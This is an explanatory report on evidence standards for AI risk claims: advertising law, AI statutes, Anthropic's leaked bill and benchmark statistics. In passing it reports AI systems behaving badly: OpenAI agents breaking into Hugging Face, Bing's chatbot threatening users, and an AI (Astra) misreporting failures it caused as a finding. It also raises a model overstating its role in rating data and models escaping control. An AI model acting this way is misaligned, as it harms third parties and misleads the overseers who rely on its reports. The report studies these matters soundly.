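Bias can enter through the starting probability, since a developer that starts at 90% needs almost no evidence. Each side can write down its starting probability before seeing the results, much as Lampa advises for test criteria. If the evidence is strong enough to convince the sceptic, their different starting points no longer matter.

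### Believing a claim and acting on it

A regulator who sees a 10% chance that a model is dangerous does not believe it is dangerous, but may still restrict it. OpenAI did something similar in August 2026 when it treated a model as Critical because it could not rule out that the model had the ability. Officials who separate what they believe from how they act can say publicly that a model is probably harmless and that they are restricting it anyway, without exaggerating the danger to justify the restriction.

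Different actions also call for different thresholds. Suppose two weeks of outside testing loses 1 unit of value if the model is harmless and gains 100 on average if it is dangerous. Testing is then better than doing nothing if the probability that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. If a year's ban loses 50 units if the model is harmless and gains the same 100 if it is dangerous, it is worthwhile only above about 33%.

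A provisional restriction needs a review date and a description of the evidence that would lift it. Otherwise, a precaution taken when the probability was 10% may still be in place when it has fallen to 1%. The EU's AI Act has a modest version of this. Under *Article 52*, as reproduced by the European Commission, a developer may request a reassessment six months after the Commission has designated its model as a systemic risk, and the request must give "objective, detailed and new reasons".

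The error-cost rule does not determine who should gather the evidence. One practical reason to give most of that work to the developer is that it holds the model, the training records and the failed tests. Outsiders who allege a danger should still have to show that it is credible, or a rival could stop a release with a rumour. At a threshold of 5%, they do not have to show much. Once they meet it, the developer must answer with evidence, much as a patent's opponent must in Europe once the patent owner has made a strong case.

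### What advertisers must have before they speak

American advertising law also requires a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices false advertising, set out this rule in a 1972 case about Un-Burn, a sunburn product that Pfizer had advertised as numbing the nerves in burned skin. The FTC dismissed the complaint against Pfizer, but it held that making such a claim without a reasonable basis is itself an unfair practice, even if nobody proves the claim false.

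How much evidence counts as reasonable depends on what lawyers call the *Pfizer* factors, which the FTC restated in a 1984 policy statement:

- the type of claim
- the type of product
- the consequences if the claim is false
- the benefits if it is true
- the cost of developing the evidence
- the amount of evidence that experts in the field would consider reasonable

The consequences of a false claim correspond to C1, and the benefits of a true one, which the public loses if the company has to keep quiet, to C2. The cost of the evidence is a useful addition because the formula omits it.

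Under the 1984 statement, companies must also have the level of proof they advertise. A company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove its claim. An AI developer that publishes a score of 99.9% is likewise telling readers that a test produced that number, and it should have the record of that test when it publishes the score.

Patent offices let applicants add data later if it supports the effect they originally described. The FTC is stricter because it judges whether an advertiser had grounds for a claim when it made it, which later tests cannot show even if they prove the claim right. Customers may also have bought the product in the meantime, and a company that has already made a claim has a strong incentive to keep testing until something supports it.

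The FTC applied the rule to an AI product in its case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate. In its April 2025 complaint, the FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of 53% on general-purpose content.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains the gap. Workado claimed 98% accuracy for all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. But according to the complaint, the underlying model had been trained only for academic writing, while Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. The figure may have been fair for student essays. *Clemens* involved a similar mistake, in which an applicant tested a material at 110°C and claimed it for lower temperatures too.

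The FTC's own figure also needs care, because its press release gives 53% as the accuracy on general-purpose content, whereas the analysis gives it as the share of non-academic AI-written text that the model classified correctly. Under the second description, the comparison with a coin toss holds only if the tool also wrongly flagged about half of human writing. A detector that caught 53% of AI text and never flagged human writing would be quite useful, though far from 98% accurate.

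Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3–0 on August 28, 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. For 20 years, Workado may not claim that a detection product works unless the company already has competent and reliable evidence, sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". It must also keep that evidence and post a description of it on the relevant web page within a day of making a claim. AI developers could voluntarily adopt the posting rule with little effort.

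Nobody has yet settled what "competent and reliable" means for AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), expects the standard to require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The FTC usually steps in after an advertisement has run. That may be soon enough for a text detector, but for a model that could help someone make a weapon, an official would need to see the evidence before release.

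### Who bears the burden under AI laws

The EU puts the burden of proof on developers of the largest models. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the AI Act's text as of July 27, 2026, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk, but the model stays classified as a systemic-risk model unless those arguments are "sufficiently substantiated".

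Below the computing-power threshold, the burden shifts to the Commission, which must find that a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, though easy to measure and hard to dispute. Classification brings duties to test the model and reduce its risks, but does not ban it. A mistaken classification therefore does fairly little harm, which under the error-cost rule justifies a presumption that will sometimes be wrong.

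California requires less. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified kind. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also summarise their risk assessments and the results, and disclose how far outsiders took part.

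Developers in California don't have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. To enforce the state's ban on false or misleading statements, the attorney general would have to show that a developer made one, and the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers added that exemption when they amended the bill and also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company that sincerely called its model safe without testing it could not use the exemption if courts read "reasonable" as the FTC reads "reasonable basis", but it might escape liability under a looser reading.

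Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law also requires too much of employees who report a danger, because of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The law is somewhat less demanding than that suggests, since employees are protected if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company poses a specific and substantial danger, even if they can't prove it. But the danger must still come from a risk that fits the definition, and an engineer who has seen one alarming test may not know whether 50 people or five are at risk.

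New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and closely follows California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a similar ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut the Act's maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one.

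From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that California and New York have no such requirement. A compliance audit can establish that a company followed the law and its own safety rules, but if the company set its danger threshold too high, a clean audit would not show that the model is safe.

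### The bill that would make the government prove danger

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for governments to have legal authority to block dangerous AI deployments. The draft grants that authority only when the risk is foreseeable and imminent, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The risk must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

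Under the draft, only a federal court could block a model, at the Commerce Department's request. The department would need to build a case of its own instead of relying on an independent evaluator's findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm that blocking would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Under the error-cost rule, this means the judge would be required to count C1 but not required to count C2.

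*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to the criticism from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino argued that courts should apply a meaningful standard because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Cimino also noted that the thresholds come directly from California law.

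The worry about abuse is fair, because a government that can stop a product on thin evidence can also threaten a company it dislikes. The appeal to California's definition is weaker. That definition determines which statements must be honest and which risks a company must assess, while the same numbers in Anthropic's draft limit when the government can stop a release. The draft also requires the risk to be imminent, whereas California's definition requires it to be material, so a model that a terrorist could use next year might be a material risk today but not an imminent one.

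Much would depend on how a court defined "risk". Commerce would have to prove that a risk exists, which it could do without proving that a disaster is probable. The ordinary civil standard might be workable if a 5% chance of mass casualties counted as a risk. But if judges required proof that a disaster was probable, they would in effect be treating wrongly blocking a model as at least as bad as wrongly releasing one.

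Mowshowitz wants the government to block a model first and argue afterwards, because some AI accidents cannot be undone. The evaluator the developer picks might also be the government's only source of information inside the company. According to Mowshowitz, the US government has already blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 in this way, and did it so haphazardly that it damaged relations with allies. Cimino had compared the draft with the law on urgent workplace dangers. Mowshowitz answers that a judge can issue a temporary order under that law without first notifying the employer.

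A temporary order could combine the two positions. A court could halt a release for a few weeks on modest evidence, since a mistaken halt that short would do little harm, and require stronger evidence before extending it. During those weeks the developer would have to open the model to testing, so that the government would not have to prove its case without access to the model.

The main rival to Anthropic's draft is the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would set standards and licences for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that Anthropic's announcement of the hacking abilities of its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, persuaded Trahan to support an earlier version of the bill.

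These laws and proposals differ most in what happens when nobody has good evidence:

| Law or bill | Who must prove what | If the evidence is missing |
|---|---|---|
| FTC advertising rule | The company must have a reasonable basis for its claim | The company may not make the claim |
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 operations | The developer must show that its model poses no systemic risk | The model keeps its classification and the duties that come with it |
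| California and New York | The state must show that a statement was false or misleading | The model stays on sale |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer must obtain an independent audit | The developer may face a fine |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | The government must show a foreseeable and imminent risk | The model stays on sale |

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

The choice between these rules is part of a wider argument about how much evidence a government should have before it regulates AI at all. The International AI Safety Report, in a passage the California Assembly quotes, says that measures based on limited evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared, especially if capabilities leap suddenly.

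A varied group has argued for waiting. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects their statements before arguing against them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, saying that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to that bill's emphasis on hypothetical risks and feared for American competitiveness. Martin Casado, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no new rules until researchers knew the *marginal* risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors wrote that "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard.

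Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, so a high bar screens out some risks more than others. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and a good record can mislead them about events that have not happened yet. The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded on its tenth mission, after nine successful ones had led engineers to neglect warnings.

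They also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation, and report that five of Bommasani's co-authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose. These are good reasons to be suspicious of such calls, but people with a financial interest in waiting can still be right that the evidence is thin.

Lawyers commonly advise companies not to put dangers in writing, since an opponent could later use the record in court. If the government must prove harm and developers have no duty to look for it, a developer is legally safer not knowing. A high standard of proof can therefore keep developers from producing the evidence needed to meet it.

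Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can justify postponing *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. They reject it as a reason to postpone *process* regulation, which governs how developers work and includes duties to register models, assess risks and report incidents. They list 15 process measures and count how many were fully in place in February 2025: nine in the EU and one in the United States. That September, Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed SB 53, which consists mostly of disclosure and reporting duties.

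The distinction fits the error-cost rule, since a measure that imposes little burden if it proves unnecessary needs little evidence to justify it. Casper and colleagues call the cost of registration "practically negligible", which is plausible for a form. It is less obviously true of the independent risk assessments also on their list, whose cost they do not estimate. Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard only where a policy is highly committal, and they too favoured incident reporting and monitoring. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, and mostly about which measures governments should make compulsory now.

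Events have also weakened part of the case for waiting. Casado wrote in December 2024 that the discussion of marginal risk still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Mowshowitz now cites the break-in as a concrete example of the danger. It is strong evidence about hacking but little evidence of whether a model can help someone make a virus.

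Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from advanced AI is meaningless because there are no past cases to calibrate it against. Their objection also applies to the error-cost rule, because if they are right, a threshold of 5% only looks precise. But declining to act is also a choice, and it makes sense only if the danger is unlikely enough or the precaution expensive enough. A government can make that choice using a range of estimates instead of a single number. With a threshold of 5%, the experts' disagreement does not affect the decision if every serious estimate lies between 10% and 40%. If the estimates run from 1% to 20%, the disagreement does affect the decision, and the government has good reason to pay for more tests.

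## Choosing the comparison and keeping conditions equal

More tests help only if they compare the new model with the right baseline. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. Anyone who quotes "twice as fast" should therefore say which models the figure covers.

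### Choosing a comparator

Announcements often say that a model is better without saying better than what. Someone judging the claim can supply the missing half in five steps:

1. Rewrite the claim as a sentence containing "than". "A leap in hacking ability" might become "finds more unknown flaws than any model criminals can already use".
2. List everything that could do the job if the new model did not exist, including people and ordinary software.
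3. Pick the closest comparator, the one most like the new model in purpose and ability. If two are equally close, use both, as patent examiners require.
4. Write down the choice and the reason for it before seeing any scores.
5. Secure access to the comparator, because developers withdraw old models.

The rewritten sentence usually determines which of the following comparators to use.

A comparison with **the developer's previous model** can support a claim that the new model has improved or become safer. It can't show that the new model leads the field, because a developer can improve a lot and still be behind its competitors. On the index Artificial Analysis published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored four points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol but still ranked below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

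Comparison with **the best rival** can support a claim to lead the field, but it can't show how much the developer's own systems have improved. Leads at the top are often small. On the LMArena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena), people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI scored between 1,481 and 1,503 in March 2026. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes between the two models.

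**A cheap open model**, which anyone can download and run, is the right comparison for a claim that an ability is new to the world or too dangerous to release. If the open model can do the same thing, withholding the new one protects few people. This comparison matters for the cybersecurity claims about Claude Mythos Preview. But beating a cheap model is poor evidence of a leap if stronger models are already on sale.

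Comparing a model with existing non-AI tools shows what AI adds. For hacking, the tool might be a fuzzer, a program that feeds random input to software until something crashes. For biology, it might be a search engine and a textbook. A model that does no better than these tools probably adds little danger. Beating them doesn't show a jump in capability, though, because last year's model might have beaten them too.

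A claim of expert performance requires a comparison with **skilled people**, and the result depends on which people and how many. Epoch AI, which runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, held a competition between teams of people and o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that the model scored 22%, above the average team's 19% but below the 35% that all the teams solved between them. The combined score gave people several attempts at each problem. The competition also used a small and unrepresentative set of problems, and Epoch AI guessed that the most informative human score was between 30% and 50%.

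Beating people on a test also doesn't show that a model can do their job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the output by the standards they apply to staff. The best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of their work if a person had submitted it. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could already do acceptably most of the time, so the average doesn't include it.

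### What has to be equal

Once the comparator is settled, both systems have to take the same test under the same conditions. Differences often show up in footnotes, labels and missing details:

| Condition | How it can differ | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The company tests a version that customers can't get | Labels such as "preview" or "experimental" |
| Scaffold | One model gets better memory or more help recovering from errors | One score from the developer and the other from a public leaderboard |
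| Tools | Only one model can search the web or run code | "With tools" beside some scores and not others |
| Token budget | One model may write far more before answering (a token is a word or part of one) | "High compute", no cost per task, or many runs without an answer |
| Attempts | One score counts the best of several tries | "Best of", "consensus" or "pass@" followed by a number |
| Prompts | The developer refined the instructions on its own model | No published prompts, or prompts that refer to one model's features |
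| Test version | The organisers added, removed or corrected questions | Different dates or numbers of questions |
| Grader | A different person, model or answer key marked each set of answers | Scores from separate reports, or no description of the marking |

A token budget that is too small can make a model look less capable than it is. Hong and colleagues had Astra run a pilot experiment on other models, and Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A human evaluator could make the same mistake, so a report should include the number of runs that ended because they reached a limit.

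A change in the test can also alter the gap between two models. In OpenAI's launch table for Astra, Astra led Sol by 0.3 points on Artificial Analysis's index. The day after the launch, Artificial Analysis described a revised index that corrected answer keys, added grading instructions and stopped counting slow but correct code as a failure. On the revised index, Astra led by four points. The revision is the most likely reason the gap grew, since neither model is likely to have changed much overnight. Either index allows a fair comparison if both scores come from the same one.

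The changing figures in OpenAI's launch post may have had a similar cause. Fortune found that the FrontierMath score listed for Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back to 83%, and that Fable 5.1's score changed along with it. This suggests that OpenAI had changed a setting or a set of questions that affected both comparators, but readers can't confirm that without a description of the test conditions.

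Good descriptions of test conditions are short. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* states that models tested on unsolved problems get a Python tool, a command line, web search and up to one million output tokens per attempt. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* includes the prompt for an earlier test, which sets a 30-second limit on each Python call. An outsider could reproduce most of the setup from details like these.

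Evaluators disagree about whether "equal" should mean the same settings or the same effort. Using one scaffold for every model is easy to check, but that scaffold may suit one model better than the others. Tuning the scaffold to each model shows what each can do, but evaluators must check that every model gets as much tuning as the developer's own. The same settings are better for a claim about the model itself. For a claim about products, each company's own setup is reasonable if the cost per task is similar. For a claim about danger, evaluators should look for the best performance they can get from every model, because an attacker would do the same.

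### How extra attempts can create a jump

Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each task, and its attempts are independent. If it gets three attempts at a task, all three fail with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, so at least one succeeds 78% of the time. A company that gave its old model one attempt per task and its new model three could report scores of 40% and 78% even if the two models were identical.

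Three attempts can produce other scores too:

| A task counts as solved if | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The only attempt succeeds | 0.4 | 40% |
| At least one of three succeeds | 1 − 0.6³ | 78% |
| At least two of three succeed | 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ | 35% |
| All three succeed | 0.4³ | 6% |

Which score matters depends on the use. The 78% matters to a hacker who can see at once whether an attack has worked, while the 6% matters to a hospital that needs the right answer every time. Someone who gets three different answers and can't tell which is right gains little from one of them being correct.

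In practice, some tasks are easy for a model and others are beyond it, so its attempts are not independent. Suppose the model always solves 20% of the tasks, never solves another 40%, and solves each of the rest half the time. It still averages 40% on one attempt. With three attempts, it solves seven-eighths of the uncertain tasks on average, which brings the total to 20 + 35 = 55%. Extra attempts would add nothing if the model either always or never solved each task.

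Epoch AI saw this levelling-off when it ran GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, 32 times on FrontierMath. It concluded that another 100 attempts would not reveal many more problems the model could solve. Even after adding runs by many other models, it expected the total share solved to stay below 70%. Newer models have since scored above 80%, so that ceiling is out of date, but the pattern explains why no formula can convert a best-of-32 score into a single-attempt score, and why the developer has to publish both.

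### Two comparisons that went wrong in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. When Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025, it scored about 10%. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or a different set of questions. The two sets contained 180 and 290 problems, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*.

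The model had changed as well. ARC Prize, which had tested a preview of o3 before its release, said the public version was a different model tuned for chat and products. It also said every released version used less computing power than the preview. On ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles, ARC Prize had measured the preview at 76% with limited computing power and 88% with the limits lifted. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI also said the company had optimised the released model for speed and everyday use.

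These differences can explain the gap without assuming that the announcement was false, but the published score was still for something customers couldn't buy. OpenAI's own models also ranked differently in Epoch's tests. Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that o3 came third, behind the smaller o4-mini, which scored between 15% and 19%, and o3-mini.

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 reached second place on LMArena with an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version that developers could download ranked 32nd when it was listed later. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had also tested 27 versions privately on the site in the month before the launch. LMArena let a few large companies do this without publishing every result, so the companies could pick the version with the best score.

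Picking the best score exaggerates ability even when every version is equally good. Suppose chance alone makes each version's score vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 such scores will be about 20 points too high on average, nearly equal to the 22 points that separated the top four companies in March 2026. In practice, the versions would differ somewhat, and choosing the better ones is ordinary product development. A developer can remove the bias by choosing a version and then measuring it again with new votes.

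Singh and colleagues analysed about two million votes and 243 models. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and also that they entered private versions themselves to measure the effect. They recommend that LMArena publish every score permanently and limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time.

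### Changing one thing at a time

An *ablation* is an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to find out how much that part contributes. When a developer launches a new model and a new scaffold together, the simplest ablation is to run the old model in the new scaffold. Running the new model in the old scaffold as well completes the picture. Suppose the four results are:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
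|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 55% |
| New model | 50% | 75% |

The announcement would report a 35-point jump, from 40% to 75%. The new model adds 10 points in the old scaffold and 20 in the new one. The new scaffold adds 15 points to the old model and 25 to the new one. Each change makes the other more useful, so there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them. Averaging the two estimates for each change credits 15 points to the model and 20 to the scaffold, but an honest report would give the scores for all four combinations of model and scaffold.

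The ARC-AGI-3 results for Sol and Astra cover three of the four combinations of model and scaffold. There is no score for Sol in the richer scaffold on the same games, because OpenAI tested Sol with better memory on the public set.

The number of combinations doubles with each additional change. A new model, scaffold, token budget and set of tools would require 16 tests. A developer that can't run them all can start with the complete new system and put back one old part at a time, which takes five tests. These show how much the new system depends on each part, though they can miss parts that substitute for each other. If web search and a larger token budget each let the system solve the same problems, removing either one may make no difference.

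Some gains can't be tested this way. Nobody can rerun a year of research at Anthropic without Claude to see how much slower it would have been. METR had to use records to rule out other causes. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the improvement, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. But its estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, so the 80% figure is much weaker evidence than a controlled comparison would be. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

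### Testing for contamination

A comparison between two models is unfair if one has already seen the test questions, even if both take the test under the same conditions. To check for this, testers usually change the names, numbers and wording of the questions while keeping the difficulty as close as they can, then run both models on both versions.

Suppose the old model scores 50% on the original questions and 47% on the rewritten ones, while the new model falls from 80% to 62%. The old model's small drop suggests that the rewritten questions are slightly harder. The new model's drop is 15 points larger, probably because it had trained on some of the originals. Its lead shrinks from 30 points on the originals to 15 on the rewritten questions. The old model is most useful for this comparison if its training ended before the test came out, since it can't have trained on the questions.

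Testers can also give a model the first half of a question and ask for the rest. An exact continuation is strong evidence that the question was in the training data. A failure proves little, because a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it. Testers can instead use material that appeared after training ended, as OpenAI did with newer software flaws.

None of these checks would catch a developer that trains heavily on questions resembling the test. Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of data from LMArena and tested them on ArenaHard, a separate set of questions drawn from the same kind of user requests. Raising the share of LMArena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%. The models got better at the requests LMArena's users tend to make, which may not help people with different needs. Testing on questions from another source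 would show how far the improvement carries over. Developers also had uneven access to LMArena's data, with Google and OpenAI each receiving about a fifth of it while 83 open-weight models shared about 30%.

Artificial Analysis keeps some of its tests private because secret questions are harder to train on. But outsiders then can't check the answer keys for mistakes, and the firm's corrections in September show that answer keys do contain them. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private organisations that hide parts of their tests. An independent reviewer with no model to sell could check the private tests without publishing them.

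A secret test can't count as unseen until its owner has said who has the questions and answers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns its content. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know OpenAI was involved. When Epoch announced the partnership, it also failed to explain what data OpenAI could see.

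### Who marks the answers

A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a number matches the answer key. Essays, research plans and most office work need a judge, who should be independent of the developer and blind to which model produced the work. LMArena keeps its voters blind by hiding the models' names until they have voted. When developers grade their own models, the judges are often neither blind nor independent.

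In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, where Anthropic published the figure, based it on ratings by the company's own models. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives the March figure as 1%, on a scale that Epoch AI developed. AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work in August, but Anthropic said that none of the work it measured was fully autonomous.

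A rater model from the same family as Claude may share its blind spots or be too ready to credit it. Suppose the rater recognises 90% of the work that Claude led and wrongly credits Claude with 10% of the rest. If Claude actually led a share s of the work, the rater will report 0.9s + 0.1(1 − s). A reported share of 26% would then correspond to a true share of 20%.

But with a rater that made so many mistakes, false credit alone would have pushed the March figure to about 10%, and the reported figure was 1%. If Anthropic used the same rater in the same way both times, the rater can hardly have falsely credited Claude with more than about 1% of the work in March. The rise is therefore more believable than the exact level. The rise could still be misleading if Anthropic changed the rater, or if Claude began describing its work in a way that made its role look larger.

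Anthropic could test for this by having one fixed model re-rate samples from both months. Outside researchers could then rate some of the same samples without seeing the model's ratings, and Anthropic could publish how often the researchers' ratings differed from the model's. The company has said it will bring in evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor these figures.

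A company's own employees are not independent judges of its model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of the relevant tests were saturated, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff, who knew the work better than an outsider would but were judging their employer's model.

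## Testing whether the gain is real and larger than the trend predicted

A new model can score higher than an old one under equal conditions, with independent marking, and still be no better, because a test includes only a sample of the possible tasks and that sample may happen to suit one model. Even a gain that luck cannot explain may be no larger than earlier progress predicted.

### How much of a score is luck

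The *standard error* of a score measures how much it would typically vary if testers drew a new set of similar tasks each time. For a model that solves a share p of n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a model that solves 60% of 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/500), or 2.2 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, here from about 56% to 64%. If testers repeated the test many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the score the model would get on an unlimited supply of such tasks.

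Suppose a new model solves 65% of the 500 tasks, with a standard error of 2.1 points. If the two results came from separate samples, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.2² + 2.1²), or about 3.1 points. Dividing the five-point gain by 3.1 gives a *z-score* of about 1.6. The gain is not statistically significant by the usual convention, which requires a z-score above 1.96 because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only 5% of the time.

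But both models attempted the same 500 tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing them task by task, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores and tells nobody which model is better. Suppose the results are:

| | New model succeeds | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model succeeds | 265 | 35 |
| Old model fails | 60 | 140 |

The two models had the same result on 405 tasks, so the comparison depends on the other 95. If the models were equally good, the new model would have an even chance of winning each of those 95 and would win about 47.5 of them, with a standard deviation of 4.9. It won 60, which is 12.5 more than expected, or about 2.6 standard deviations (z ≈ 2.6). A split at least this uneven would happen by chance only about 1% of the time, and the confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 9 points.

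Readers could not have learned this from the scores alone. If the two models' successes had been unrelated, the counts would have been about 130 and 105 with the same scores, instead of 60 and 35, and z would have been 1.6 again. A developer that wants credit for a small gain should therefore publish the results for each task, or at least these two counts.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

These calculations assume that the tasks are independent, and often they are not. MGSM, a mathematics test, contains 250 questions, each in ten languages, so its 2,500 items provide far fewer than 2,500 independent pieces of evidence. When Miller accounted for this overlap in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error nearly doubled. It tripled on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages.

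The same correction could make the gain in the example statistically insignificant. Suppose the 500 tasks come from 100 programs with five tasks each, and the differences between the models have a correlation of 0.5 within each program. The standard error then grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 1.7, and z falls from 2.6 to 1.5.

Models also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such statistics, notes that one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Repeated runs reduce this noise but not the error that comes from which questions happen to be on the test. In one of Miller's examples, a second answer to each question cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds in total. Treating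 ten runs of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent results would therefore make the standard error far too small.

Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that applied to the paired example, the correct z would be between 1.0 and 1.5. The paper also describes a simple safeguard, comparing two sets of answers from the same model. Any difference between them is noise, and a claimed gain should be clearly larger than that difference.

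Small tests can detect only large gains. Miller estimates that a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, and its standard error at a score of 94% is 1.7 points. The six models in OpenAI's launch table are within 3.4 points of each other, and six equally good models that answered each question once could easily differ by that much. For the same reason, a small test that finds no significant gain is weak evidence that there was none, which matters when a developer cites such a test to show that a model is not dangerous.

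Error bars also don't account for mistakes in how a test is run. In one test, the model has to make a small language model train faster. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that this test had been running on several types of processor, which affected the scores. When Anthropic reran it on fixed hardware, one model's score rose by 59% and another's hardly changed. Opus 4.7's lead over Opus 4.6 went from 16% to 65%. The bug hid most of a gain here, but it could as easily have created a false one.

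### Picking the best result from many

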